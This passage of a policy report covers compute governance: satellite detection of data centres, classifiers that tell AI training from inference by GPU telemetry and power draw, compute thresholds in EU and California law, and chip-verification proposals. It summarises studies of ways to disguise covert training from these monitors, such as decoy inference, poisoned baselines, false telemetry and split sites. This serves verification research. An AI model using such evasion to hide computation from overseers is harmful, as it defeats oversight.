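The Federation of American Scientists limits its study mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings or cities and lack the usual visible features. By that standard, only the last row is clearly visible. Moonshot AI could have trained Kimi K3 in a building that would not have stood out to satellite analysts, and outsiders know about its 20,000 chips from Bloomberg's sources. The fourth step of the argument therefore holds for the largest training runs, but not for every developer of a trillion-parameter model with a million-token window.

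Epoch AI wrote when it launched its database that it is "hard to hide the massive chillers" that keep the equipment from overheating. This is convincing for a campus of several hundred megawatts in one place, which must release its heat, has a conspicuous substation and power lines, and has thousands of people working on the site. To conceal such a campus, a government would also have to silence suppliers and local officials.

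A developer could avoid this by dividing the chips among smaller sites. Ten 45-megawatt buildings would be enough for the run in the last row. Each would be below the size the Federation of American Scientists studied and could sit among ordinary data centers. Communication between the sites would then be the main obstacle to training, though not to serving users.

Better chips also make a given amount of compute harder to see. At Omaha, 40,000 H100-equivalents took up a whole 79-megawatt building in 2024. Epoch AI projects that the same computing power will need only 8 megawatts in the building it expects in mid-2028. The largest campuses will remain visible because developers keep adding chips, but the computing power that made a project conspicuous a few years ago could soon fit in part of an ordinary data center.

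Nobody knows how well these methods would work against someone trying to hide a data center. Nearly all the sites in Epoch AI's database belong to companies that announced them, applied for permits or at least made no effort to disguise them. A state could put accelerators in an old factory that already has a large power supply, or place the cooling equipment under a roof. The heat would still escape, and thermal satellites might detect it. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve details down to 3.5 metres, which the Federation of American Scientists considers fine enough to pick out buildings and similar features. But factories give off heat too, so an analyst would need some other reason to suspect a warm roof in an industrial district.

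## Telling training from inference, and rules based on training compute

The last step of the argument is that observers who can see the world's accelerators can tell who is developing advanced AI. To do that, they also have to know what the chips are doing. The same data center can be used to train one company's model and later to serve another company's customers, as Colossus 1 was. Regulators face the same problem, because several laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

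### Four reasons to govern AI through compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the best-known case for such rules in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms for four reasons. It is detectable, because large training runs need big, power-hungry data centers. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and operations. Finally, a handful of companies control the supply.

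The concentration of suppliers is as strong a reason as ever, because it doesn't depend on what people do with the chips. The other three reasons are weaker when much of the computation serves users or generates text for reinforcement learning. A service can consist of many small copies in ordinary buildings, which are harder to detect than a 450-megawatt training run. A cloud company can close an account, but nobody can take Kimi K3 back from the people who have downloaded it. Counting also becomes ambiguous, because a service doesn't have a set beginning, end and total number of FLOP as a training run does, and its total depends largely on how many customers it has.

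Excludability also depends on where the chips are. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) lists the data-center regions of six large cloud companies in October 2023. Only 39 countries had any, and only the United States and the Netherlands had regions that offered the H100, then the best GPU for training. A government without such chips on its territory has little training compute to withhold. The list is old, and it doesn't show how many chips each region had, because the companies keep those numbers confidential.

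### How training and serving differ from outside

In a typical large training run, thousands of chips compute gradients at the same time and then exchange them. The exchange takes less power than the computation, so the site's power draw rises and falls with every training step. In an inference service, each copy of the model processes a changing batch of requests at its own pace, so the fluctuations of different copies partly cancel out.

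Traffic between chips can also help distinguish training from inference. Copies of a model serving users need to exchange little data, but copies in training have to combine their gradients after every batch. The earlier estimate for training DeepSeek-V4-Pro across two sites was about 1,700 gigabits per second between them. If 100,000 users each send 128,000 tokens every 29 seconds, their text adds up to only about 14 gigabits per second. But a low-communication training method like DiLoCo might need just 3.5 gigabits per second, which could go unnoticed among the users' text. Within a site, long contexts also make training and inference harder to tell apart, because prefill machines send large KV caches to decode machines.

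Training and inference differ more in what they store in memory than in how much of it they fill. V4-Pro takes up about 26 terabytes in training, at 16 bytes per parameter, and 0.9 terabytes when it serves users. But serving programs usually fill the remaining memory with KV caches, so memory looks nearly full in both cases.

A cloud provider's own records are the simplest evidence. They show who the customer is, how many chips they rent and for how long, and how those chips are connected. Someone who reserves 10,000 closely connected chips for two months and keeps them busy day and night is probably training. The load on an inference service usually follows its customers' waking hours.

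### Experiments on classifying workloads

The lowest-overhead way to monitor an Nvidia GPU is to read its built-in sensors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) recorded nine measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. It used a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish training from other work. The program was right 98.2% of the time and mistook about 3% of the other work for training.

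Rahman and Tajdari also tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguise, improving the classifier after each round. In the last round, they assumed the evader knew exactly how the classifier worked. One disguise placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that neither window was mostly training. The improved classifier caught 43% to 87% of these attacks when they were of kinds it had not seen before. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs. The multi-GPU result matters more because nobody trains a trillion-parameter model on one GPU.

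All this assumes the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the machine could send false ones, or replay readings recorded during ordinary inference.

An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. The samples covered 17 open models, during training and inference, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI workloads with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power during the optimizer update, when the chip rewrites the model's parameters. The drop probably occurs because memory bandwidth limits this step.

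Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways to disguise training, such as splitting the update into pieces or mixing real training with decoy inference. Their improved classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth was to train only a small set of added parameters (a method called LoRA) among a lot of decoy inference. The classifier detected this 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time once they added a separate test for the dip in power. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish on time.

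Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so a new way of disguising training might fool them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead recorded only the permitted work, which was inference and idling, and flagged anything that looked different. In tests with a small model on one H200, this method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is low for one chip, but 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would have to look for patterns across many chips.

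The weak point is the recording of permitted work, which the inspector has to make on the operator's machine. If the recording leaves out a kind of permitted work, the monitor usually gives constant false alarms, which the inspector notices. A recording that secretly includes training is worse. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm's threshold. The monitor then missed every window of one hidden run without raising more false alarms. Testing it with known training did not reveal the fault, because the monitor still flagged undisguised training.

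In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training in the power supply of a whole site, which avoids the huge job of fitting a probe to every GPU. Their method follows the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, and needs a meter that takes only two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of the samples without a main training run.

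Varying the amount of work per step enormously was the only one of eight disguises that worked well, hiding training in up to 73% of the samples. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of such runs, and in small-scale tests the irregular steps increased the computation needed for training by 93% to 267%. The results are encouraging, but the power data came from a simulation, and any other work with a similar rhythm would also be flagged as training.

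Recognising training is easier than measuring how much of it there is. The same three researchers, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could miss if the operator had declared some legitimate work. The answer depends on how much the energy per operation can vary:

hidden operations ≤ (spread in energy per declared operation × declared operations + spread in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

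Energy per operation varies widely with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. An operator can therefore use less energy on the declared work and put the savings into hidden work, which also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. From measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that the meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. That is a worst case, but they found a schedule that hides at least 41%. This is roughly as much as an ordinary training run would do on the same chips, since a typical run achieves about 40% of peak speed, though the hidden operations may be in a format less suited to training. Under the strictest extra conditions, which include letting the inspector repeat the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work falls to 5.9%.

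### How long contexts and reinforcement learning blur the line

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists several signs of frontier-scale training: the number of accelerators, steady use near peak speed and characteristic traffic between chips. Long-context serving can show all of them to some degree. For example, Meta's million-token prefill ran on 128 chips at 63% of peak speed, passing keys and values around a ring of servers.

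The prefill's power draw may even have risen and fallen at a rate similar to training's. The prefill took 77 seconds for 126 layers, or about 0.6 seconds per layer. If power dips slightly between layers, the dips come about 1.6 times a second, just inside the range of 0.3 to 1.7 times a second in which Kimpson and colleagues looked for training. The prefill bursts in their simulated service lasted only a tenth of a second, so they didn't test a prefill this long.

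Real training can also fall outside the range. By the earlier estimate, one batch of V4-Pro's training takes 4,700 H100s about 15 seconds. The method could presumably search for slower rhythms, but a five-minute sample would contain only 20 batches.

Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from inference because much of it is inference. In the earlier illustration, generating attempts took nearly three quarters of the chip time. Chips that only generate attempts compute no gradients, so they would draw power in much the same way as chips running a coding service. The main difference is that they regularly receive new weights, about 900 gigabytes at a time for V4-Pro, while a service receives them only when its operator updates the model. That difference could disappear if models start learning from their work after release.

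*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules, and notes that no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute exists yet. Classifying workloads as training or inference is still useful for conventional pre-training, but it is much less likely to find a developer that improves its model mainly through reinforcement learning spread over many sites.

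### What a training-compute threshold counts

A training-compute threshold is the number of FLOP used in training above which a rule applies to a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵. Above it, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

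The EU count is cumulative. It includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, but not answering customers' requests after release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate the total either by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved, or by counting six FLOP per parameter for each training token.

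California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes by the developer. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the heaviest duties, which are to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. All developers above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents. Developers work out for themselves whether they have crossed the threshold, and they don't have to tell the state how many operations they used.

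From October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with their security and risk-management practices, as Rahman and Tajdari recount. The order also covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. With this second threshold, the government would have known where the largest clusters were, whatever their owners trained on them. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

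The table compares the earlier estimates of pre-training computation with the two thresholds in force.

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Above the EU's 10²⁵ | Above California's 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | borderline | no |
| Kimi K3 (if trained on 33 to 45 trillion tokens) | 2.0 to 2.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
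| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |

Whether a rule covers a model can depend on which computation is counted. The figure for V4-Pro leaves out attention and reinforcement learning. Generating and learning from a trillion tokens in reinforcement learning would add about 4%, enough to put the model just over the EU's threshold. California's law probably doesn't cover K3, the largest open model when it came out. Even if all 20,000 chips that Moonshot AI reportedly rented had worked on K3 for 60 days at 40% of peak, the total would be about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the law's threshold.

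A million-token context window has little effect on whether a model's training compute exceeds either threshold. V4.1-Flash has a window of that size, and its training compute is well below both thresholds. Llama 3.1 405B has a window an eighth as long, but its training compute is above the EU threshold.

### Capability that the thresholds miss

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift towards inference could undermine rules based on training compute. If a model gets better results by reasoning for longer, its developer or users can make it more capable after training without adding to its training compute. For example, reasoning nearly doubled V4-Pro's score on the million-token retrieval test MRCR without changing its weights.

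Ord distinguishes this from inference during training, when a developer uses a model's long reasoning to produce training material for the next version. Inference during training has less predictable effects, because the improvements end up in the model itself and can build on each other.

Serving uses a lot of computation. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as serving, so a service matches its model's pre-training computation once it has processed three times as many tokens as the model was pre-trained on. For V4-Pro, that is about 99 trillion tokens. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, though many of these were probably cached and took much less computation.

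Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, argues more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data and methods let small models overtake larger ones, so a fixed threshold soon covers the wrong models. V4.1-Flash fits this argument, since it roughly matched V4-Pro in most respects with less than half the computation. Hooker recommends thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk.

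Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommend it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, and small developers can tell immediately that the rule doesn't apply to them. The EU's law works partly in this way. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

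This is a fair defence against Hooker's criticism, provided that regulators use the other criteria. It is weaker against Ord's, because a filter that runs once, before release, misses what users can later get from the model by paying for more reasoning. Regulators could require tests at high reasoning effort, but someone can always spend more on reasoning than the tester did.

Both laws already count reinforcement learning, which closes part of the gap. Some choices remain difficult, such as how much of the computation for Kimi's nine teacher models a rule should count toward K3.

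Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with spending on AI research as one possible trigger. A threshold on total compute would work similarly. A threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP a year would cover any company that ran at least about 80,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of peak all year. Epoch AI estimates that each of the five leading laboratories had several times that many at the end of 2025. The rule would apply however a company divided its chips between training and serving, so regulators would not need to tell the two apart. But it would miss Moonshot AI if the company has only the 20,000 chips it reportedly rented. It would also cover companies that use most of their chips for advertising or search. If the rule exempted them, inspectors would again need to know what the chips were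 used for.

### More direct ways to find out

Cloud providers could tell regulators much of what outsiders now have to guess. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) suggests that providers keep records of large customers and check what those customers report. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when the government changed a year later.

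A customer could avoid such reporting by splitting a run among several providers, none of which would see enough of it to report. Detecting this would require one authority to combine the providers' records. Companies that run AI on their own chips, such as Google and Meta, have no outside provider, so they would have to report on themselves.

A chip register would list who owns each advanced accelerator and where it is, and be updated after every sale. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over allegations that chips had gone to China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang denied knowing of this, and that a senator challenged an earlier statement that he had counted every chip shipped to the company. With a register and inspections, a government could count the chips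 itself, which might have helped in this case.

Location checks could show whether a chip is where the register lists it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away, because light in fibre can't make a longer round trip in that time. Network delays make the estimate less precise, and the method fails if someone extracts the key. The result shows which country or region a chip is in, but not what it is computing.

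For that, Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's records of its training runs. The sample can be small. If 20,000 of a million registered chips take part in a secret run, 150 randomly chosen chips include at least one of them with a probability of

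1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

Detecting a run on 2,000 chips would require a sample of about 1,500 chips. Snapshots would also help distinguish training from serving, because weights change at every step of training but normally stay the same during serving. Chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning would fall in between, because they receive new weights only from time to time. The method requires secure chips and a complete register.

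*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also discusses meters inside the chip that would count its computational activity. The chip could then report how much computation it had done, which a power meter can't measure well. Other methods the paper discusses would let a customer prove facts about a workload without revealing the code or data.

Countries that don't trust each other would probably want several verification methods at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and interviews with staff. The Federation of American Scientists suggests satellite images as a further check. On-site inspectors could find out far more than satellites can, but they have to know which sites to visit, so a secret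 data center remains the hardest case for any agreement.

### The law in December 2026

The EU has the most developed rules. Developers of models above its compute threshold have had duties since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines and by evaluating models itself. It can also demand information about how a developer trained a model. The UK has no compute threshold in law, and its AI Security Institute tests leading models only by agreement with developers.

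In the United States, the states have acted first. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Congress has three major proposals before it, none of which is law. Hashim and colleagues report that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much the regulator would see for itself:

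- Under the FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would evaluate models, and there would be no binding federal safety standards. The original version, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), had duties that increased with the size of the developer, as well as audits and incident reports.
- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but developers would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would therefore learn about every such model before the public did.
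- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would test models before the company used them even internally. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act would reveal the most, because it would cover unreleased models, which satellite images and price lists reveal nothing about. It would also let the regulator require limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input to limit, and enforcing a limit would require a reliable count of the chips used for research. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will by then use about 11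 times as much.

On 7 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Under the bill, large developers would have to publish a breakdown of their compute every month, which outsiders could verify. It would show how much goes to customers, how much to research and development, and how much to making AI less risky. The bill would also limit how much compute developers can spend on making their systems more capable. If it passes, anyone could read figures that Epoch AI has so far had to estimate from leaked memos, cloud bills and power capacity.
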